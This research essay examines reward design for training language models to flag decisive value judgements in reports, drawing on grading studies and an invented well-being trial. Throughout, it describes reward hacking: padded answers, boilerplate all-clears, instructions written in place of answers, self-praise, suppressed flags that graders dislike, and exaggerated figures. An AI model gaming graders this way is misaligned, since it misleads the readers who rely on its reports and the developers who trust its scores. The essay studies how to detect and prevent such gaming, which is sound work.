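The deduction for a false all-clear, *v*, is essential to stop the model from giving one it thinks is probably false. If the model's six estimates are independent, the probability that nothing was decisive is about 0.20. At a charge of 0.50, flagging A alone earns 0.10 on average. If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, reporting that nothing was decisive earns 0.20 on average, so the model would give the all-clear despite thinking it 80% likely to be false. If *v* is also 1, the all-clear earns −0.61 on average. On the twin report, after reruns had lowered all six estimates to 0.02, the all-clear would earn 0.77 on average, and the model would be right to give it.

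A model could attach the same boilerplate all-clear to every report: "We tested our value judgements and none changed the result." If nine in ten training reports had no decisive choice, this would earn 0.80 on average. To discourage this, developers could use more reports with planted choices and require the model to name the contested choice that came closest to changing the conclusion. A statement such as "Giving extra weight to the worst off would have reduced the gain to 0.12" is easy to check against the reruns and hard to write without doing the analysis.

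### Easy points that make up for a missing flag

Flags are usually only part of what a grader scores. If it adds up points for many criteria, a model can leave out the decisive choice and earn the points back elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a repair called protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it. With *W* for the combined weight of group *k*, and *q* equal to 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each one missed, the reward is

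$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a rubric for the trial gives 3 points each for naming the measure of well-being, saying that people disagree about it, giving the result for mood and describing the dropouts. A report that does everything except give the result for mood scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. If the three criteria about the measure form an all-or-nothing group, the score falls to 3 out of 12, or 0.25. A failure clause could also cancel the group's points if the headline still said that the scheme "improved well-being" without naming the measure.

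The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, with three separate runs for each reward. An AI judge scored coverage using a benchmark's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness using physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
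| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, sorted into groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Ordinary training raised coverage while halving appropriateness, much like the reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. A limit on flags could likewise shorten the list without improving the choice of flags. Changing the weights didn't help either. One overall score did about as well as the protocol-level rubric, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. The damage seems to come from scoring each criterion separately and adding the results.

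The protocol-level rubric only partly fixes the problem. The model trained with it still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness and wrote answers about three times as long, because points still add up across groups. Two AI judges compared the two models' answers without a rubric and disagreed about which were better.

This test measured medical quality rather than caveats, but one case resembles a buried flag. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the physicians' criteria required that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. The model trained on added points failed with an answer of about 10,900 characters, while the model with the protocol-level rubric passed with about 5,300.

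The researchers also found an easy way to inspect a reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With protocol-level rubrics, the changes were +2.2 and −2.2. A developer could likewise add a needless mention of carers to one copy of a report, delete the result for mood from another, and see which edit changes the score more.

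### Credit for things the report never said

Grouping criteria won't help if the grader gives credit for something the response doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gives it the points anyway.

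To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required while keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A developer could test a flag grader the same way by deleting the sentence about mood.

In Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, the grader gives three scores on each criterion, and only the lowest counts. The scores measure whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. If a criterion requires a report to name its measure, "Well-being can be measured in different ways" might score 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content, so it would earn 0.1. The method also multiplies the total by (1 + *Q*)/2, where *Q* is the lowest of the scores for relevance,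 coherence and concision. Padding can therefore reduce a response's reward by at most half, which may not be enough to prevent padding that otherwise raises the reward a lot.

Between stages of training, the method rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. On PubMedQA, a test about medical abstracts, it raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered scores by 1.22 points on a test of health conversations and by 2.59 on one using dental X-rays. Training a model from the start with the finished rubric recovered only 5% of the full method's gain on the health conversations, so better wording alone was not enough. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once. They list "defensive qualifications" among the empty statements that earn credit,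 but tested medical performance, not whether models wrote better caveats.

A grader can also be required to quote the text that earns each point. *OPD Before RL* used this requirement in a regrading that cut one model's average score from 0.830 to 0.404. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Most of the drop came from stricter grading instructions, which included the demand for quotations. Checking the quotations accounted for only the last step, from 0.422 to 0.404.

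Another model in that study learned to write instructions instead of answers, such as "Provide a quantitative example", and earned full marks for one such response. The equivalent flag would be "Discuss how the measure of well-being affects the result." Stricter grading lowered that model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The researchers used quotations to regrade and evaluate answers about science and health. They didn't use them as a reward during training, and they didn't test caveats. A model rewarded for passing this check might learn to write quotable sentences that are false. The reruns are still needed to check a figure such as −0.10 for mood, because a quotation shows only that the report contains it.

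### Changing the rubric before and during training

*Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random subset of the grading criteria at each training step. Removing 30% to 50% works best, and at least three criteria are always kept. All drafts for one task are graded on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise a draft could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

Randomly removing criteria wouldn't have fixed the invented rubric from "Why graders that check for mentions produce generic hedges", in which the boilerplate paragraph scored 0.9 and the precise flag 0.7. If one of the four criteria is removed, the boilerplate still wins in three of the four cases, and the precise flag wins only when the criterion about noting limits is the one removed. Random removal makes the reward for a shortcut less reliable, but before the algorithm standardises the scores, it changes only the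 scale of the average gap between the drafts.

The results are still encouraging for large rubrics. A stronger judge than the one used in training scored Qwen3-8B's medical answers from late in training at an average of 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria removed. In science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. The models' best scores during training differed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline in scores. On the science questions, both models would have done better if training had stopped at its best point. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a lower medical score than removing none. Nearly all the results come from single runs.

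Of the repairs, this one came closest to being tested on caveats, because some of the science criteria call for a discussion of limitations. The 8B model met 52.4% of these without dropout and 64.8% with half the criteria removed, but a 4B model showed no gain (51.0% and 50.5%). Discussing the limitations of a field's methods also differs from flagging a value commitment in one's own analysis.

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had one model write a bad response that satisfied every criterion, a second confirm that the response was bad, and a third revise the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead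 of writing a response that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. These tests measured general quality, but for value flags, the attacking model could write padded hedges and false all-clears, and developers could see which ones earn full marks.

### Telling models not to add needless caveats

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles that the company trains its models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Developers who write a rule against needless caveats therefore still have to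 measure whether the model follows it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well its models adhere to the document, but a general adherence figure wouldn't show whether a rule about caveats worked.

An unplanned result in *OPD Before RL* suggests that rewards can undo an instruction. The model that learned to praise its own answers had first imitated a teacher model that the researchers had told not to mention the rubric or the scoring. Only the teacher saw that instruction, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows that a rule used in one stage of training may not hold after the next. The stricter instructions to the grader had a much clearer effect, at least on the scores. A developer who wants fewer needless caveats should probably put the rule in the grader's prompt as well as the model's.

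### When charges produce silence

Reducing the number of flags helps only if the model keeps the right ones. The table shows how the penalty changes the model's behaviour in the invented trial, using its estimates from before the reruns. The last two columns are averages per report.

| Charge per flag | Choices flagged | Decisive choices missed | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B, D, F, C | 0.01 | 3.77 |
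| 0.12 | A, B, D | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| 0.20 | A, B | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | A | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | None | 1.24 | 0 |

At a penalty of 0.70, the model does not flag A even though it rates A as probably decisive. A developer who counted only needless flags would consider this model excellent. The untrained medical model had a similar advantage on appropriateness because its cautious answers left out most of what the detailed rubrics required.

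The right charge for a flag depends on how much the reader gains from it. If learning of a decisive choice is worth twenty times the trouble of reading a flag, the charge should be about 0.05, or somewhat more if extra flags also weaken the important ones. Adding a penalty *m* for omissions lowers the threshold for flagging from *c* to *c*/(1 + *m*). A charge of 0.50 with an omission penalty of 1 therefore produces the same list as a charge of 0.25 with no penalty, so a developer who changes either the charge or the penalty should reconsider the other.

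Grader mistakes make the model more likely to stay silent. Suppose the grader recognises only 70% of the flags that name a decisive choice. At a charge of 0.50, a choice is then worth flagging only if its probability of being decisive is above 0.71, so the model stops flagging A. If the grader recognises familiar disputes more reliably than unfamiliar ones, the model will learn to flag the familiar ones. It could then leave out the carers' objection to F, even in a study where that objection reversed the result.

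Readers' preferences can have the same effect. In the earlier example of how training can suppress a flag, readers gave 0.3 points less to a report whose flag weakened its main finding, which acts as an extra penalty on such flags. If the ordinary penalty is 0.40, a flag that leaves the finding looking strong needs a probability above 0.40, while one that weakens it needs a probability above 0.70. The model would omit A at 0.60 but include a flag at 0.45 if it left the finding looking strong. Lowering the penalty for all flags wouldn't remove this bias. The developer would have to stop rewarding reports for seeming impressive, or ask readers to rate them only after learning the results of the reruns.

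Rules that favour specific flags can also encourage false precision. Suppose only 100 participants had answered the question about mood. The estimate of −0.10 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to +0.29, so the trial couldn't show whether mood had fallen or risen. If the model wrote "We would have found that the scheme left them slightly worse off (−0.10)", the flag would pass the swap test and the quotation check, but it would make the minister too confident that the choice of measure mattered. It would be better to write that too few people reported their mood to tell whether it improved. This sounds more like a hedge, but it is specific to this trial and lets the minister know what is missing. A grader should give it full credit, and do the same when a model truthfully reports that nobody measured mood.

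Developers can watch for these problems by raising the penalty on flags gradually and testing the model on planted choices after each increase. They should record misses separately for choices that weaken the finding and choices that don't, and for familiar and unfamiliar disputes. If the number of flags falls by half while the model still finds nearly all the planted choices in each group, the penalty is removing surplus flags. If misses rise mainly among choices that weaken the finding, the model is learning to leave out flags its graders dislike.

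## Rewarding a flag by what it lets readers decide

When rules score the text of a flag, a model can still earn points without helping the minister. A developer could instead give the report to readers with different values, ask each what they would do, and reward the flag if it helps more of them decide well. Mentioning a value judgement would then earn nothing unless it helped a reader decide.

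A reader decides rightly if she does what she would have done after studying the full analysis, including the results under every alternative. If $s_0$ is the share of readers who decide rightly without the flag and $s_1$ is the share who do so with it, the reward is

$$R = s_1 - s_0$$

### Ten readers of one report

Suppose ten people read the invented report and say whether they would back the part-time work scheme. Six care about life satisfaction and four about daily mood. The full analysis gives +0.20 for satisfaction and −0.10 for mood, so only the six should back the scheme.

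| What the report contains | Satisfaction readers who decide rightly | Mood readers who decide rightly | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Generic hedge | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Long list | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Precise flag | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 10 | +0.4 |

These responses are assumed rather than measured. With no flag, all ten readers believe that the scheme "improved well-being" and back it. The generic hedge makes half of each group withdraw their support, which corrects two mood readers but misleads three satisfaction readers. The long list puts the result for mood last, and only half of the mood readers read that far.

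In the twin trial, where mood also rose, all ten readers make the right decision without a flag. A hedge that made half of them withdraw would score −0.5. But a needless flag that changed nobody's decision would score 0, so the developer would still need to penalise each flag.

No published experiment appears to have used readers' decisions to reward value flags. Researchers have tried similar rewards on other tasks, but applying their results to flags is an inference.

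### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs that help readers make well-calibrated predictions. A reader is well calibrated if the things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The researchers took trivia questions with known answers and had the model write a paragraph on each topic. A reader then used only the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct one:

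$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* the paragraph, *y* the correct answer and *f* the reader's forecast. The score drops steeply as the probability readers give the correct answer approaches zero, so a paragraph that makes them confident of a wrong answer gets a very low score. The rule is "strictly proper", which means the average score is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a reader who gives it 70% scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 for giving it 90% and −0.69 for giving it 50%.

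People would have been too slow to read every draft, so the researchers trained small models to imitate Claude 2's forecasts. The model writing the drafts was Llama 2 7B, which is small and old by current standards. The researchers penalised it for moving too far from its starting point, to stop it from exploiting quirks in the artificial readers.

| Training | Correct answers, human readers | Calibration error, human readers | Calibration error, simulated readers |
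|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.367 |
| Taught to state its confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Then rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

Calibration error is the average gap between readers' confidence and how often they were right. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", before any reader-based reward was applied. The model rewarded for accuracy stated no confidence, so its readers treated nearly everything it wrote as certain. The reader-based reward reduced the error further, though the confidence intervals for human readers overlap slightly. This reward also worked less well on unfamiliar subjects, with an error of 0.342 on biomedical questions.

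A developer could use the same rule for flags by asking readers whether daily mood rose. Suppose a reader thinks a rise is 80% likely with no flag and 60% likely after a generic hedge. The hedge raises her score from −1.61 to −0.92 when mood fell and lowers it from −0.22 to −0.51 when mood rose. If mood falls in half of all reports, the hedge raises her average score from −0.92 to −0.71, but if it falls in only one report in ten, the hedge lowers her average from −0.36 to −0.55. A generic hedge can therefore earn a reward when readers trust reports too much. It still earns much less than a flag giving the result for mood, which would let her score −0.05 in every case if it left her 95% sure of the truth.

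### Training on people's decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards explanations for leading to good decisions. People judged whether a person or GPT-5.4 had written a short text, using an explanation that suggested features to look for. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements. With ordinary explanations, they were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

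The researchers used these judgements to train a simulator that estimates *q*, the probability that a person would judge a text correctly after reading a particular explanation. They then trained a model to write explanations, with the reward

$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

and a charge for length. In a randomised experiment, people who read the new explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. This was 8 to 12% better than with explanations from models trained in other ways, such as for their own accuracy at the task or for explanations that an AI judge preferred. The figure of 51.3% comes from the earlier data collection, so comparing it with 63.7% is less reliable.

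Shu and colleagues also give a reason not to train on readers' ratings. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the design that helped people most received the worst ratings. A minister might similarly give a higher rating to a report that hides the fall in mood, but a reward based on her decision would not favour that report.

### Asking the reader first

A system that writes for one person can ask what she cares about. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question *a* after a conversation *h* as

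$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

where *o* is the answer and *U*(*y*) is how useful the outcome *y* would be to the user. In words, it is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. An assistant advising one of the ten readers at random should recommend the scheme, and will be right 60% of the time. If it first asks whether she cares more about satisfaction or mood, it can always be right, so the question is worth 0.4, the same as the precise flag. Asking whether carers count as unemployed is worth nothing, because the advice would be the same either way.

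*Information gain* instead measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to ask the questions that score highest on it. If readers are evenly split about carers, asking a reader about carers gives an assistant 1 bit of information about that reader's views, while asking about satisfaction and mood gives 0.97 bits. A reward for information gain would therefore slightly favour the question about carers, even though it affects nobody's decision.

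*CLEAT* (2026) separates the two. It trains a controller to predict how much a question would improve the outcome, after subtracting the downsides of asking, compared with letting the agent continue alone. Subtracting $s_0$ from the reward for flags has a similar purpose, because the model gets no credit for decisions that readers would have made correctly without the flag. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares how well a model predicts the correct answer with and without the user's reply. It freezes the scoring model, since the reward could drift if the model in training also did the scoring. A developer should freeze a simulated reader for the same reason, at least within each stage of training.

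M R and colleagues tested their approach on image generation. They took descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small model for recovering those details by questioning a simulated user. Training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% with the same number of questions. When the model couldn't ask questions, training made no clear difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

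They then tested the model with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce a photograph. The trained model's images matched the photographs somewhat better, even though people answered fewer of its questions per round (2.8, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model). The writer of a published report can't question each of its many readers, so the report still needs a flag.

### Readers who never get tired

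Simulated readers may notice flags that people miss. If a simulated reader studied every page, a model could put the result for mood in Appendix C and still earn +0.4.

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that in tests of where people first click on a page, models tend to choose labels whose wording resembles the task. A simulated reader told to care about mood might likewise go straight to the word "mood" on page 14. Models don't read everything equally well, though. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), reward models' performance varied with the length of a response and the position of the error in it. But a model may not miss the same things the minister would.

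In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested how simulated readers respond to hedging. They used the published results of an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and two of the simulated readers relied on answers about college mathematics.

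| Reader | Confident wording | Doubtful wording |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 0% |

Doubtful wording reduced people's reliance by 75.5 percentage points but Phi 3.5's by only 11.5. A developer who used Phi 3.5 in place of human readers would conclude that hedges barely affect reliance.

Wang and Hu also tested larger models with a different method, and the best of them missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Repeating the experiment with people would give an error of about 3.5 points by their calculation, and assuming no differences would give 4.6. All the models were open models from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also had to guess which questions had appeared with which wording.

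One response is to limit what simulated readers see. Some could get only the headline and others only the first page. M R and colleagues simulated impatient users with the formula

$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

where *p* is the number of questions a user answers before stopping and *B* is the maximum. Applied to a list of six flags, the formula implies that everyone reads the first item and 24% reach the sixth. Moving the result for mood from first place to last would then cut the reward from +0.4 to about +0.1, so the model would learn to put it near the top without a separate rule about order.

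The formula is only a guess about how people lose patience. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear benefit, even when the test users were impatient too (65.9% of details recovered, against 69.1% for the model trained with patient users). Real people also stopped sooner with the better model, which the formula didn't predict. M R and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have communicated enough. A minister might similarly stop reading once she feels she has her answer, which could be as soon as she reads a headline saying that the scheme "improved well-being".

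### Informing readers or steering them

Rewarding a model when readers decide correctly can teach it to influence them whether or not they understand the issue. Shu and colleagues criticise earlier systems that picked explanations to make people agree with an AI's recommendation. Their own explanations give no verdict, because people may accept a verdict instead of judging for themselves. But their reward would still favour any wording that led people to the correct answer, even if it persuaded them for bad reasons.

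Using readers with different values gives some protection. Suppose the model writes "This scheme made people miserable" and all ten readers withdraw. Only the four mood readers are right, so the reward is −0.2. If there were six mood readers and four satisfaction readers instead, the same sentence would get +0.2, but the precise flag would get +0.6.

Exaggerated figures are harder to discourage, because all ten readers would still make the right decision if the model falsely wrote that mood fell by 0.40. The grader can check the figure against the reruns, and the developer can add readers who care about mood but would accept a fall of up to 0.20 in exchange for the jobs. Those readers should back the scheme, but the exaggerated figure would lead them to oppose it.

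A report could also change what readers care about. If it persuaded the four mood readers that only satisfaction matters, they would back the scheme and say afterwards that they had decided as they wished. Developers should therefore record readers' values before showing them the report, and judge their decisions by those values. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their values when they learn new facts, and the reward would count that as a mistake.

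### Knowing what each reader should decide

Band and colleagues knew the answers to their trivia questions, and Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text. M R and colleagues created their right answers by assuming that the user wanted exactly the details the researchers had hidden. They acknowledge that real preferences can be uncertain or change. To score value flags, a developer needs the results of the alternative analyses and a description of each reader's values, though Winsberg doubts that anyone can state values precisely enough to give them to someone else.

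Many readers will care about both satisfaction and mood. If a reader gives satisfaction a weight of *w* and mood a weight of 1 − *w*, the scheme's value to her is

$$0.20w-0.10(1-w)=0.30w-0.10$$

A reader should back the scheme if *w* is above one third. At *w* = 0.35 the scheme is worth 0.005 to her, so she loses little by rejecting it. A reader who cares only about mood loses 0.10 by backing it. The developer could therefore score each wrong decision by how much the reader loses from it, instead of counting all wrong decisions equally.

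With real people, the developer could start by asking participants what matters to them, without asking for exact weights. Half, chosen at random, would then study the full analysis with someone available to answer questions, while the rest would read the flagged report. If 90% of the mood readers with the full analysis opposed the scheme, and 85% of those with the flag did, the flag would be almost as useful as the full analysis. Showing both to the same person would work less well, because she might stick to her first decision. The full analysis is also an imperfect standard, since sixteen results could confuse people.

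### Whose decisions count

The reward depends on who the readers are. If nine of the ten cared about satisfaction and one about mood, the precise flag would earn only +0.1, and a penalty of 0.15 per flag would be enough to stop the model from writing it. If one reader in a hundred would change her decision because of how the study counted carers, a flag about them could earn at most +0.01. The developer therefore makes a value judgement by choosing the readers, and that choice applies to every report the model will write.

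The developer could give each group equal weight or count only the group that makes the worst decisions. The table shows the rewards under each rule, using the same assumed responses as before.

| What the report contains | Every reader counts equally | Every group counts equally | Only the worst group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic hedge | −0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Long list | +0.2 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
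| Precise flag | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The precise flag gets the highest reward under all three rules. But when only the worst group counts, the generic hedge gets as much as the long list, because half of the mood readers decide rightly and the harm to satisfaction readers is ignored. A rule meant to protect minorities could therefore bring back boilerplate. Weighting groups equally avoids this problem but can give a view held by two people as much influence as one held by fifty. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group. Publishing the list of readers and their weights would at least let others object.

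### Simulated readers or real ones

Human readers are too expensive to score every draft during training. Band and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.85 per task and expected each task to take at most three minutes. Their training ran for 1,500 steps with 512 drafts each, or about 768,000 drafts, and paying people to score them all at that price would have cost roughly $650,000.

Testing a finished model is much cheaper. If 80% of readers decide correctly with one flag and 60% with another, about 80 readers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference, at a total cost of about $140 at the same rate. Detecting a difference between 65% and 60% would take about 1,470 readers per version and cost $2,500. The real cost would be higher, since reading a policy report takes longer than three minutes and officials are harder to recruit than crowdworkers.

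People can also be unreliable readers. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers and kept 15, then dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Those five may have been careless, but dropping them may also have made people and the simulated reader look more alike than they are. Even afterwards, people's estimates of the trained model's confidence correlated with Claude's at 0.63, compared with 0.89 between one person and another.

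*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concludes that simulated users can suggest what might go wrong but can't reliably estimate rates or effect sizes. Developers can't correct the results of simulations by a fixed amount, because the error can change direction with task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents succeeded with real users on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

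Simulated readers are therefore most useful for rejecting bad flags. If a capable model given the whole report can't tell that mood fell, a busy minister probably won't either. But the model's success would be only weak evidence that she would notice.

For training, a developer could follow Shu and colleagues and build the simulator from human decisions. At $0.85 each, 21,263 decisions would cost about $18,000, far less than having people score every draft. But a simulator trained on people's responses to old flags may misjudge the new kinds of flag that a model learns to write. The developer should collect fresh human decisions between stages of training, much as *CLEAT* updates its estimates of a question's value while the agent is learning.

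Real readers, drawn from the same groups as the panel that identifies disputed values, should also judge the finished model on new reports. If the model's flags help simulated readers decide better but don't help real readers, the model has probably learned to tailor its flags to the simulator.
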